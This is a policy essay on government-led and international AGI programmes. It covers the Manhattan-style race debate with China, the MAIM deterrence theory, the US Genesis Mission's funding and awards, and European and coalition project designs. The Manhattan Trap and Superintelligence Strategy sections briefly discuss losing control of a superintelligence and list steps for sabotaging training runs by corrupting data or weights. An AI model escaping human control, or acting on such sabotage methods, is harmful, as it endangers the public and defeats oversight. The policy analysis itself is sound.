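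The report does show that China wants to lead in AI as an industry. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes heavy subsidies for chips, robotics, batteries, aviation and AI, aimed at self-sufficiency and global dominance. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission's judgement that the two countries are "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology. China's 2017 national AI plan aims to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 and sets a target of 1 trillion yuan for the industry's size. A government could pursue all of these goals without trying to build a system that outperforms people at everything.

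Kuiken answers that the United States shouldn't wait for proof. He told Axios that Americans should assume they may be surprised at any time by how advanced China is, and should not rely on intelligence agencies to warn them. He said this shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that surprised many in the United States.

DeepSeek is good evidence that Chinese developers are capable, but it is little evidence of what the Chinese state is trying to do. The United States has misjudged a rival before. In the late 1950s American officials and politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and their warnings helped to justify a large military build-up. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

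The public evidence was still limited in 2026. In October, Rendall and colleagues concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The visible Chinese effort consists of an industrial policy and the long-term investment in research and talent that The National Interest described. No Chinese equivalent of the commission's plan is publicly known.

A secret Chinese programme is possible, but one large enough to win would be hard to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. China could still move quickly if its leaders changed their minds. In 2024 the chip analyst Dylan Patel estimated that China could build a gigawatt data centre in about six months and gather its chips there, but noted that it had not done so. The premise that China is racing is therefore unproven and currently looks more likely false than true.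 An American crash programme could lead China to race by persuading its leaders that they had to respond.

### Theft, and what a state programme would add

The claim that China would steal American work is easier to believe than the claim that it is racing to AGI. The report *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories. Outsiders cannot check a claim this sweeping, but model weights are an obvious target for any intelligence service.

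Aschenbrenner bases his case for a government project largely on the danger of Chinese espionage. In *Situational Awareness* he argues that no private company could withstand a determined effort by Chinese intelligence, whereas the government could vet researchers, monitor them constantly, make them work in sealed facilities and guard the data centres. He also argues that the head of a company should no more command a superintelligence than a nuclear arsenal. Courts, elections and military law have restrained the American government for centuries, whereas he thinks the special governance structures of AI companies failed at their first test.

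However, Katzke and Futerman expect secrecy to put off some of the best researchers, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that a large share of top AI researchers are Chinese nationals, who might not pass the vetting. Secrecy can also fail, as it did when Soviet spies got into Los Alamos despite the Army's precautions. Putting the work in one place would give an enemy a single target.

The risk of theft is also a weak reason to go faster, because if China can copy whatever American developers produce, a faster American programme gives it better models to copy. The natural response is to protect the models that companies already have. Congress took a small step towards this by telling the National Security Agency to write guidance on preventing theft and sabotage, according to Lawfare. Intelligence agencies could do much more to protect the companies without merging them or setting a date for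 AGI.

The claim that the state would be quicker is the weakest part of this premise. Private investors already finance frontier models on a very large scale. A government could add money and priority access to chips, but it would also have to combine companies that have different technical approaches and compete for the same customers. Aschenbrenner admits he is not confident that a government project would be competent. The premise is most convincing on security, which doesn't require a race.

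### The Manhattan Trap

The remaining premise is that racing would not itself cause a disaster. Asked about losing control of AGI, Kuiken told Axios that there were "definitely risks along the way", but that he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. His answer assumes that someone would be in control of AGI.

*The Manhattan Trap* is the most careful attack on this premise. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions that they think the case for racing needs: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, rational and concerned above all with their own survival. They don't try to show that superintelligence is near. They argue that a race would be extremely dangerous if both assumptions are true.

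The first danger is war. If China believes that an American project will end its ability to defend itself, it has a strong reason to attack the project before it is finished, with hackers or even missiles. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack, and find a problem with each. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The project might stay secret, but its size makes that unlikely. China might think it could still win, but then the race would be so close that neither country would have time for caution.

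Espionage makes the problem worse. If China can steal the research, it can keep pace at American expense, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack. This is a serious difficulty for Aschenbrenner, who wants a secure lead so that the United States can slow down and solve safety problems, because on his own assumptions that kind of lead would also frighten China most.

The second danger is losing control of the system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that it would be both worse and more likely if the assumption of a decisive advantage is correct. Losing control of an AI that could defeat every army would be worse than losing control of any weaker system. Such an AI would also probably have improved extremely fast, leaving little time to check whether the old methods of control still worked.

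The third danger arises if the programme succeeds. The few people in charge of a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that the United States would have over China. They could carry out a coup, and a secret wartime project would give Congress and the courts little chance to prevent it.

These dangers lead the authors to reject the view that a race is tragic but unavoidable. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the choice is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Their illustrative payoffs look like this, with the American payoff first:

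| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(The paper prints the two unequal cells the other way round, which fits its argument only if the column player's number comes first.)

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by doing the same and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets nothing by holding back and 1 by racing. With these numbers, holding back has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance that China will also hold back is more than one in nine. An agreement could therefore work even if inspectors sometimes missed a violation.

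The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone, which is set at 2. If it were 9, the United States would need to be more than 50% confident that China would hold back before doing so itself. If it were above 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma and both sides would race. A commissioner who thinks that American engineers can control a superintelligence, and that American institutions would survive having one, would choose a high number. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons for a low one, but the two camps disagree about how large the risk is.

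Another of their examples shows why the evidence on China matters. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they regard both outcomes as equally fatal, they will build it. If they thought the chance of China building it was only 5%, they would hold back. A false belief that China is racing could therefore start the race.

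The authors are optimistic that an agreement could be verified, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites could see. They also expect such a project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That expectation has aged worse than the rest of the paper, because companies openly train frontier models for sale in the largest data centres, and satellite images cannot show whether the next model will be a better office assistant or something much more dangerous. Inspectors would need access to the training itself, which is harder to agree on. The authors warn that verification would also become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with much less compute.

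### Superintelligence Strategy

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also think that a race would provoke China, but they don't rely on an agreement. They expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems close to a strategic monopoly. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already exists.

*Superintelligence Strategy* directs this argument at the commission's plan in particular. It describes a scenario in which the government uses the Defense Production Act to send chips to a desert compound, where researchers try to build a superintelligence that will dominate the world. It argues that China could see the compound from space and would not wait to find out whether the Americans succeeded or lost control. The scenario is somewhat unfair to the commission, which asked for contracts with companies and mentioned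 neither a compound nor world domination. But the commission did ask for a race, and China would probably judge the project by that aim.

The authors describe how sabotage could escalate:

1. Spies read a developer's internal messages and find out what to target.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training data or the weights, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the data centre's cooling or its power supply.
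4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centre.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think the early steps would usually be enough. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so developers might not realise somebody had interfered. Defence would be much harder. A data centre above ground cannot currently be protected against hypersonic missiles. One deep underground would take three to five times as long to build and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

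To make this standoff more stable, the authors propose that governments state clearly what they would attack and how, build large data centres away from cities, and accept inspections so that nobody attacks a facility that only runs chatbots. They would also keep advanced chips away from terrorists and hostile small states. The United States would compete by making its own chips and using AI in its economy and armed forces. These proposals allow considerable state involvement, but not a bid to reach superintelligence alone.

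The argument's weak point is its comparison with nuclear deterrence. Everybody would notice a nuclear attack, and each side knows roughly what would provoke one. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI can't be counted like missiles or aircraft, and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. China might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Secret sabotage also wouldn't deter a government from trying again if it never realised its project had been sabotaged. If it did notice, the attack could start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

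Private developers are also a test of the theory. Its authors say that some of the world's most powerful companies are already running several "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence. If MAIM already holds, rivals should be preparing to sabotage these projects too, though the public might not find out. Rivals may be holding back because companies appear to want customers, and a rival government can hope to buy or copy what they make. A national programme with the stated aim of beating China to AGI would remove any doubt about its purpose, so it could be more dangerous than the same research done by the same people in a company.

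## The Genesis Mission: the US federal programme that exists

The US federal government runs a large AI programme, the Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up scientific research by giving scientists AI tools, supercomputers and government data. This differs from a race to AGI, which Congress has not funded. President Trump launched the mission on 24 November 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) directs it at national challenges in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), published on the day of the launch, adds a ten-year goal of making American scientists and engineers twice as productive and their work twice as influential.

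The order makes the secretary of energy, Chris Wright, responsible for the work, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, coordinates the other agencies. Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, directs the mission. The department was an obvious choice to lead because it has 17 national laboratories, powerful supercomputers and about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff.

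### The platform and its deadlines

The order's main requirement is the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system that connects the department's computers with federal datasets, AI models and laboratory equipment. It will include foundation models for particular sciences (large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks) and AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own. An agent could propose a new material, have a robotic laboratory make it, and use the measurements to choose the next experiment.

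The order gives the secretary a series of deadlines, counted from the day Trump signed it:

| Deadline | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 23 January 2026 | Send the science adviser a list of at least 20 national challenges |
| 90 days | 22 February 2026 | Identify the computing, storage and networks available to the mission |
| 120 days | 24 March 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add others securely |
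| 240 days | 22 July 2026 | Review the laboratories' capacity for experiments directed by AI |
| 270 days | 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |
| 1 year | 24 November 2026 | Report to the president on progress |

The department probably met the first deadline. Skinner, writing for SSTI, a group that follows innovation policy, dates the release of 26 challenges to February 2026. That fits the order's timetable, which gave the science adviser another 30 days to expand the list, but doesn't prove that the secretary sent his version by 23 January. It is unclear whether he finished the inventory of computers within 90 days, because that was an internal task.

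The department presented the platform in a pre-recorded video on 22 July, a month before the 270-day deadline. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that some in the audience were slightly disappointed not to see a live demonstration, while others were glad to see anything. The director of the Savannah River laboratory said his staff looked forward to using the platform "as it emerges", which suggests that it was still unfinished. The order required the secretary only to "seek to" demonstrate a working version, so he arguably complied, but a video is weak evidence that the platform worked on a real problem.

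### What companies give and receive

On 18 December 2025 the Department of Energy announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI among them, along with the chip makers Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Cerebras and Groq, but not Meta. Such memorandums usually record an intention to work together and do not oblige either side to deliver anything. The department described the signatories as "interested in collaborating" and gave no terms in its announcement except that products for the mission would not depend on one type of hardware.

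In February 2026 the department set up the Genesis Mission Consortium to organise this cooperation. The contractor RTI International runs it through a body called TechWerx. The consortium had 41 industry, nonprofit and philanthropic members in July, and about 70 organisations were taking part by November.

Companies mostly contribute computing time, access to their models, and technical help. Researchers use the models through the platform's "Model Access Gateway", where they can choose a model and start work without buying access separately. In return, the companies get to work with government scientists and may gain access to federal datasets and machines. They give up much less control than DuPont did in the Manhattan Project.

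The order leaves intellectual property terms to the secretary, who must later write clear rules on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercial use, including for inventions that result from AI-directed experiments. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that research teams typically keep their inventions while the government gets the right to use them. Federal research grants have generally worked this way since the 1980s. Such a rule would not by itself give the government any rights over a model that OpenAI or Anthropic had already trained at its own expense.

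The order is stricter about security. Outside partners must follow uniform rules on access to data, models and computers, as well as the laws on classified information, privacy and exports, and the department must vet everyone who uses the platform. Gil said in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that his teams use AI to attack and defend their own systems. Whether a developer may use what it learns from federal data to improve its commercial models still depends on the individual agreements.

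### The first awards

In March 2026 the Department of Energy invited research teams to apply for a share of $293 million (*Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission*). Large teams had to include a private partner, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. The department reports in *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) that the call drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, twice as many as any comparable call by the department.

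On 22 July the Department of Energy selected 278 projects, about one in 18 submissions. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) breaks them down by type of lead organisation: universities led 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4. Companies were much more common as partners than as leaders, and the teams included 157 companies and 142 universities. The largest project, on nuclear energy, is worth $60 million over three years. Selection only opened negotiations, and the department kept the right to withdraw an offer before paying.

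Most of these projects were in Phase I, which funds small teams. On 8 October the Department of Energy added six more Phase I awards and 12 Phase II awards, which go to larger teams for longer projects. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the value of the Phase II awards as $159 million. With one of these, Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a detailed computer simulation of its experimental fusion device to test ways of running it. With another, a team led by the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold and use it to train models. The department now counts 297 projects, one more than the total from its two announcements.

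### Appropriated money and announced money

The order contained no budget and made everything subject to funding from Congress, so the firmest figures are the department's own awards. In December 2025 it announced more than $320 million to begin building the platform. insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) reports that the money came from the department's ordinary appropriations and the "Working Families Tax Cut", the administration's name for its 2025 tax and spending law. FedScoop reported that the July projects accounted for $250 million. With the October awards, the two rounds total $409 million, well above the $293 million in the original call. The source of the difference is unclear.

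The best-known figure, "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" from over 15 agencies, is much larger and much less certain. It comes from the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (July 2026). Skinner reported that the 278 projects would share up to that amount, but the total is not what they received. It includes datasets and research facilities as well as grants, and the White House gave no breakdown. Kratsios told a House committee that the money would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. Much of it therefore appears to be money that agencies already had or hoped to get. FedScoop reported that the Pentagon alone expected to commit more than $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and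 over $1.3 billion in 2027.

The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office for the 2027 fiscal year, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. In November the Senate's appropriations committee proposed capping Genesis work across three of the department's offices at about $467.8 million. Lawmakers had not agreed on a final figure by late November, and a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December kept the department at its 2026 funding level. "We are limited by funding," Gil said in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

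The companies' contributions look large beside these sums. In October, 11 of them pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. The Department of Energy (2026) announced over $800 million in July but now gives the total as $2.5 billion, so the two announcements must overlap.

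Very little of this is cash that the department could spend as it likes. Amazon's cloud division, for instance, offers up to $50 million in credits over three years, which work much like a discount because approved projects can apply them to contracts they already have with the company. Credits and model access also cost the provider less than a customer would pay for them, so the headline value probably overstates what the companies give up. Researchers still benefit, since they would otherwise have to buy the same services.

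### How far the state is in charge

The state sets the mission's aim, because officials choose the challenges and decide which teams to fund. It also supplies much of what the work needs, including laboratories, supercomputers, data and grants. It keeps some influence over the results because it has rights to use inventions and controls the platform. Genesis is a joint programme by the four questions of aim, money, ownership and release, and it counts as government-led AI development where it produces scientific models and tools.

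The Genesis Mission does not lead the development of frontier models, for which the answer to all four questions is still "the company". Developers provide their finished models to the mission as they would to a favoured customer. The federal government could direct Genesis without ever telling OpenAI what its next model should do.

The Department of Energy may soon have more models of its own to release. In August 2026 it launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative, listed in *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2025), to produce models whose weights anyone can download. *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the department asked researchers and companies for advice on the plan. The government would decide whether to release such a model but would have very little control over it afterwards.

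### The comparison with the Manhattan Project

At the launch, Wright repeated the order's comparison with the Manhattan Project and added one with Apollo. The department's laboratories did grow out of the Manhattan Project, and some of the new work concerns nuclear weapons. One challenge is to use AI to design, test and certify weapon components faster. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) notes that the National Nuclear Security Administration will work on classified AI.

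The Genesis Mission is far smaller than the older projects it is compared to. At its peak, each of them cost 0.4% of US economic output, which would be more than $120 billion a year today. Of that amount, the whole $5 billion would be about 4% if agencies spent it in one year, and the Senate committee's proposal for the department would be less than 0.5%.

Genesis is also organised differently. Groves had one product to deliver, whereas Genesis has 33 challenges, from childhood cancer to the electricity grid, and no single result would complete it. Unlike Japan's fifth-generation project, it can therefore survive the failure of many of its technical bets. It looks more like a very large research grant programme with shared equipment than a crash programme.

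### Concerns about basic research

When Kratsios announced the $5 billion, he also told lawmakers that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. If agencies must find the money within shrinking budgets, AI projects are likely to displace other research. House committee members asked him about nearly $1 billion in grants that the NSF had held up. He said he did not know the details and that the NSF needed to be "more deliberative" about what it funds.

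Thousands of scientists, including several Nobel laureates, have also criticised a proposed rule that would let political appointees, instead of expert reviewers, choose which research to fund. The rule would cover federal grants in general and is not part of Genesis. Kratsios replied that too few grants went to groundbreaking ideas, and that NSF awards would still depend on merit. His answer does not address the fear that officials would favour projects with AI in the title.

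Gil has given a better answer for his own department. He told FedScoop that nobody was ordering particle physicists to "do AI", and that he wanted them to consider what it could mean for their field. One of the 12 large awards supports a basic physics project at MIT on the forces inside atomic nuclei. *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission*, an article about an award to Gil, puts this year's funding for the department's Office of Science at $8.4 billion. Genesis is a small addition to that budget. The threat to basic research looks more serious at the NSF and NASA, which have to contribute to the mission as overall research funding falls.

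Short funding cycles are another problem, particularly in basic research, where a useful result can take many years. Gil calls Genesis "a decade-long endeavor", yet its largest July project lasts three years and Congress decides its budget annually. He promises more funding rounds next year, but a laboratory cannot hire people based on that promise, and he acknowledges that the mission cannot reach its full scale unless Congress adopts it as its own.

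### Results by late 2026

The mission has so far produced mostly equipment and organisation. The department says it brought its first new supercomputer for the mission, Lux, into operation at Oak Ridge in less than a year. Gil says teams have prepared hundreds of datasets for use by AI. The laboratories have also released Genesis Agent Skills, free software that gives AI coding tools specialist guidance for scientific work, according to *DOE Introduces Advanced Coding Assistants to Accelerate Scientific Research*. Outsiders can test the software.

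Most of the scientific results have been promised but not yet delivered. GridFM 2.0, a project led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, is supposed to simulate up to a billion electricity grid scenarios in 24 hours. Gil said in October that the Phase II teams had "already demonstrated what is possible", but the department's announcement described what each project would do and gave no measured results. The first teams were selected only in July, so it would be unreasonable to expect major discoveries by December.

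Nearly all the evidence of progress comes from the department and its partners. The order requires the secretary to send the president an annual report on measurable scientific advances, publications and prototypes, through the science adviser and the budget director, but it does not require an independent evaluation. The goal of doubling scientific productivity would be hard to check, because Gil applies it to the roughly $1 trillion that he says the United States spends on research each year, and there is no agreed way to measure what that money produces.

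## Proposals for a multinational AI project

The Genesis Mission serves one country's scientists. Other proposals would have several countries pool their money, chips and researchers, and supporters often call the result a "CERN for AI". They use the name for three different projects:

- A shared research facility would give scientists computers, data and models that no university could afford alone. It would work much like CERN itself, and companies would go on building frontier models as before.
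- A European developer would build general-purpose models that compete with American and Chinese ones and that people have better reason to trust.
- An international AGI project would bring the most advanced work into one organisation under several governments.

A shared facility would not change competition between AI developers, a European developer would add a competitor, and an international AGI project would try to replace the existing competitors. Someone who wants Europe to catch up with OpenAI could therefore support a European developer but oppose an international AGI project, which would restrict what European companies may train.

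### The Centre for Future Generations' design

The most detailed plan for a European developer is *Building CERN for AI*, which the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a week after the Stargate announcement. Its premise is that European AI projects have lacked computing power, money and concentrated talent. The new institution would study how to make AI reliable, use what it learned to train large models, and develop uses for them in fields such as cybersecurity and electricity grids. At least a quarter of its spending on compute and staff would go to basic research, so that work with quick commercial returns did not crowd it out.

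The founders would be the EU countries, the other European Economic Area countries, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay much less and take part only in lower-security work. The other members could suspend a country, or in serious cases expel it, for passing on technology without permission.

The Centre for Future Generations recommends setting up its proposed project as a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to run research with countries and companies. A treaty organisation like CERN would take years to set up, whereas EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, started work ten months after the European Commission proposed it. A Joint Undertaking can also pay competitive salaries,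 although EuroHPC chose restrictive hiring rules and had only 36 staff when EU auditors reviewed its 2023 accounts.

Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), who wrote the blueprint, propose three boards:

- The Member Representative Board has one political representative from each country. It appoints the executive director and can replace them, sets the terms of membership, and approves major decisions to scale up or release models.
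- The Mission Alignment Board audits whether the institution is keeping to its purpose, and plans how oversight should tighten as models become more capable.
- The Scaling and Deployment Board consists of independent experts who advise on releases and check that the institution follows its own safety rules.

Under the proposal by Petropoulos and colleagues, companies would advise the project but not govern it. Countries' votes would depend partly on how much they invested, though the proposal does not give exact weights. Major decisions would need a weighted supermajority, and a Commission representative could break ties. The proposal would keep politicians out of daily management because governments might otherwise steer money to their own industries.

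Sensitive work would be done at a central site with strict security, while computing hubs and less sensitive research would be spread across Europe. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, had already called for about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on no more than five linked campuses. Using several sites also helps politically, because more countries get something for their money.

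The institution would publish the weights of its early models. Once publishing became too risky, it would license weights to vetted companies in return for funding. It would keep the weights of its most dangerous models private and sell only access to those models. Reddel and Pataki propose that the institution pay its members dividends from the income.

The plan is careful about oversight, but it requires the institution both to improve Europe's competitiveness from the first day and to put trustworthiness first, and these aims can conflict. If a rival released a popular but unreliable product, the governments on the main board would want to protect their investment, and they would have the final say on whether to release something similar.

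### What the European Commission has done

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, told a summit in Paris, "We want to replicate the success of CERN in Geneva." She announced a €200 billion investment plan that includes very large data centres called gigafactories (Swissinfo, *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*).

One of the Commission's later schemes, RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), is a kind of shared research facility. In October 2026 the Commission invited companies and foundations to pledge models, computing time, data and training to researchers. Nvidia, Google DeepMind and the French developer Mistral were among the first to pledge, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*. These pledges are much like the ones companies made to the Genesis Mission.

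Under RAISE, CERN itself plans to work with Mistral to build a physics model called Flare, trained on billions of simulated particle collisions. Flare would replace some of the specialised programs that now identify particles. Marchandon reports in *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* that the partners gave no budget or timetable.

The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which the Commission launched with EuroHPC in February 2026, comes closer to a European developer. It offered one winner up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year to train a model with at least 400 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), according to Key4biz's *AI, la strategia Ue per creare un ecosistema digitale “Made in Europa”*. In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The model will cover all 24 official EU languages and be openly available, according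 to Pala's *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* (2026).

The challenge is arguably a small government-led AI programme, because the Commission set the aim, supplies the computing time and requires an open release. It also relies heavily on one team, and the newsletter aicentral points out in *Sovereign Compute* that Europe has no fallback if EUROPA fails. The Commission was more cautious when it bought cloud services in April, splitting a €180 million contract between four suppliers, according to Corriere Comunicazioni's *Sovranità, il Frontier AI Grand Challenge va al consorzio Europa*.

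These schemes can be criticised as a CERN in name only, because none of them creates a central laboratory with its own long-term research staff. Such a laboratory is the core of both CERN and the think tank's blueprint. A Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the reference to CERN was symbolic and that the initiative was normally for EU countries, so Switzerland, which hosts CERN, might be left out.

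The Centre for Future Generations also considered the EU's earlier AI Factories far too small. These factories give start-ups and academics access to supercomputers. The spending limit for one factory would cover about 5,000 GB200 chips, while OpenAI was building clusters of more than 100,000. Gigafactories could narrow this gap but would not by themselves provide a common research programme.

Whether the Commission's scheme resembles CERN makes no difference to a biologist who needs computing time. The criticism matters much more for frontier models, because a developer has to keep training new ones and EUROPA has won computing time for only one year.

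### Brundage's plan to merge frontier efforts

Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes an international AGI project that would grow out of existing companies. Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI. He thinks the companies and countries that join should work in this order:

1. They design and build chips and data centres that are secure against even the most capable thieves and saboteurs.
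2. They test each other's models, pool their safety research, and agree on how much risk to accept as AI becomes more capable.
3. They combine computing power, engineers and secret methods to build AI well beyond human level.
4. They spread the benefits by using the AI on global problems, offering remote access to it, and distributing weaker versions.

Security comes first because a thief could steal everyone's best methods at once if they were pooled in a poorly secured project. The steps would overlap in practice, and companies would keep improving their models during the first two.

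Brundage wants the United States to lead the project. The other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) would join early, along with Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which are essential to making advanced chips. He would also seek a partnership with the EU, and hopes that every country will eventually take part. He thinks the project would have to address the question of China before long, given China's strength in AI and Taiwan's importance for chips.

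Companies could start by contributing a small share of their computing power to the project. One might contribute 1%, a second might match it, and the first might then go up to 3%. They could also make promises that bind them only once enough others have signed. No company would then have to risk its business on the project all at once, but the companies would probably need special permission under competition law.

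The weights would stay in the secure data centres, and removing them would require a series of visible decisions involving many people. Brundage wants to keep the location of the AI separate from power over it. He gives no voting formula but suggests that higher-stakes decisions should need approval from more parties. He notes that a country with a secret AI project could use its vote to delay the shared one, so he would leave some decisions to randomly chosen people with no stake in the outcome.

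Brundage is unsure what to do about military uses, and he does not say how companies would share the commercial rights to what they built together. The second gap is serious because a developer cannot decide whether to merge its main business into a project without knowing what it would get in return.

### Forethought's coalition of democracies

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, published a draft treaty as part of *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). It describes the series as unfinished work that it does not plan to continue. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people, which is a stricter definition than many.

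Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and its partners developed communications satellites from 1964. The nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. Taiwan would not be a founder but could invest under the name Chinese Taipei.

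The draft treaty divides the shares as follows:

| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing, half split equally and half by population | 10% |
| Later members and companies that buy shares | 23% |

Votes would be allocated in proportion to shares, except that companies would get none. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but major ones, including choosing a contractor and releasing a model, would need two-thirds. Profits would also be divided in proportion to shares. Countries that stayed outside the project but respected its rules would receive some of the profit, access to its public models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

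The project would own its models and pay one or more companies to develop them. Members would have to stop anyone else from training a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> calculations without the project's approval. A developer that won the contract would have more money than before but, like DuPont at Hanford, would not own what it built. Its rivals would have to stop developing frontier models or get the project's permission, though they could buy shares in the project and sell smaller models.

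### The argument for a coalition

Forethought compares its plan with three alternatives: a project run by the US government alone, private companies under regulation, and a global project led by the United Nations. Its requirements for a good project lead to this argument:

1. A developer close to superintelligence may need to slow down for months, which is much easier if it has no close rivals.
2. No single country should control superintelligence, because its leaders could become dictators of the world.
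3. The United States has to agree to the arrangement, since a project would probably fail without it.
4. Private companies compete too closely to slow down, an American project would give one country control, and Washington is unlikely to accept the small say that a UN project would give it.
5. A coalition led by the United States is therefore the best option that could actually happen.

The claim about private companies is open to doubt, because a regulator could order all of them to pause at the same time. Forethought has also become less sure that a monopoly is worth having. It now thinks it more likely than before that AI will speed up AI research only moderately, and that ordinary commercial pressure will make models do what people want. If so, a monopoly would add less safety but would still concentrate power.

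Forethought argues that a coalition would prevent dictatorship because each member would fear the others and insist on checks, and because few democratic leaders want to rule as dictators, so the median leader is unlikely to. But the United States would hold 52% of the votes, so its leader's intentions would matter more than the median leader's. The coalition would offer good protection against a would-be dictator leading a smaller member such as Australia, but much less against one leading the United States.

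### One release, several voting rules

Suppose the nine founders have finished a new model and the United States wants to release it. The other eight think it could help terrorists make biological weapons, and nobody else sides with the United States. Assume that the eight smaller founders hold equal shares of just under 2% each. The last column shows what would happen if only Japan wanted to release the model.

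| Rule | Only the United States in favour | Only Japan in favour |
|---|---|---|
| One country, one vote, with a simple majority, as for most decisions at CERN | No release (1 of 9) | No release (1 of 9) |
| Votes by share, with a simple majority, as for Forethought's ordinary decisions | Release (52%) | No release (2%) |
| Votes by share, with a two-thirds majority, as in Forethought's draft treaty | No release if all shares carry votes (52%) | No release (2%) |
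| Two-thirds of shares and two-thirds of founders, as in Forethought's summary of its plan | No release (1 of 9 founders) | No release (1 of 9 founders) |
| Half the votes equal and half by founders' investment, with a two-thirds majority, as one version of the European blueprint's rule | No release (44%) | No release (7%) |
| Unanimity | No release | No release |

Forethought's summary requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, but its draft treaty leaves this requirement out. Companies' shares carry no votes, and the 10% for countries in good standing may entitle them only to profit. If so, and if no other country had bought shares yet, the founders would cast all the votes and the United States would have 52 out of 67, or 78%. It could then release the model over the objections of all eight allies. Its share of the votes would fall below two-thirds only after other countries had acquired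 more than 11% of the project in voting shares.

If all shares did carry votes, the nine founders would together hold 67%, barely enough to meet the two-thirds requirement. One small founder could then block a release that the others wanted, unless later members made up the difference. Brundage worries about this because a country that objects on safety grounds might be stalling to benefit its own developer.

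Withdrawing a released model would be harder for the allies, because the United States could block it with its 52% of the vote whether the treaty treated withdrawal as an ordinary decision or required a two-thirds majority. The allies therefore need to win the argument before release.

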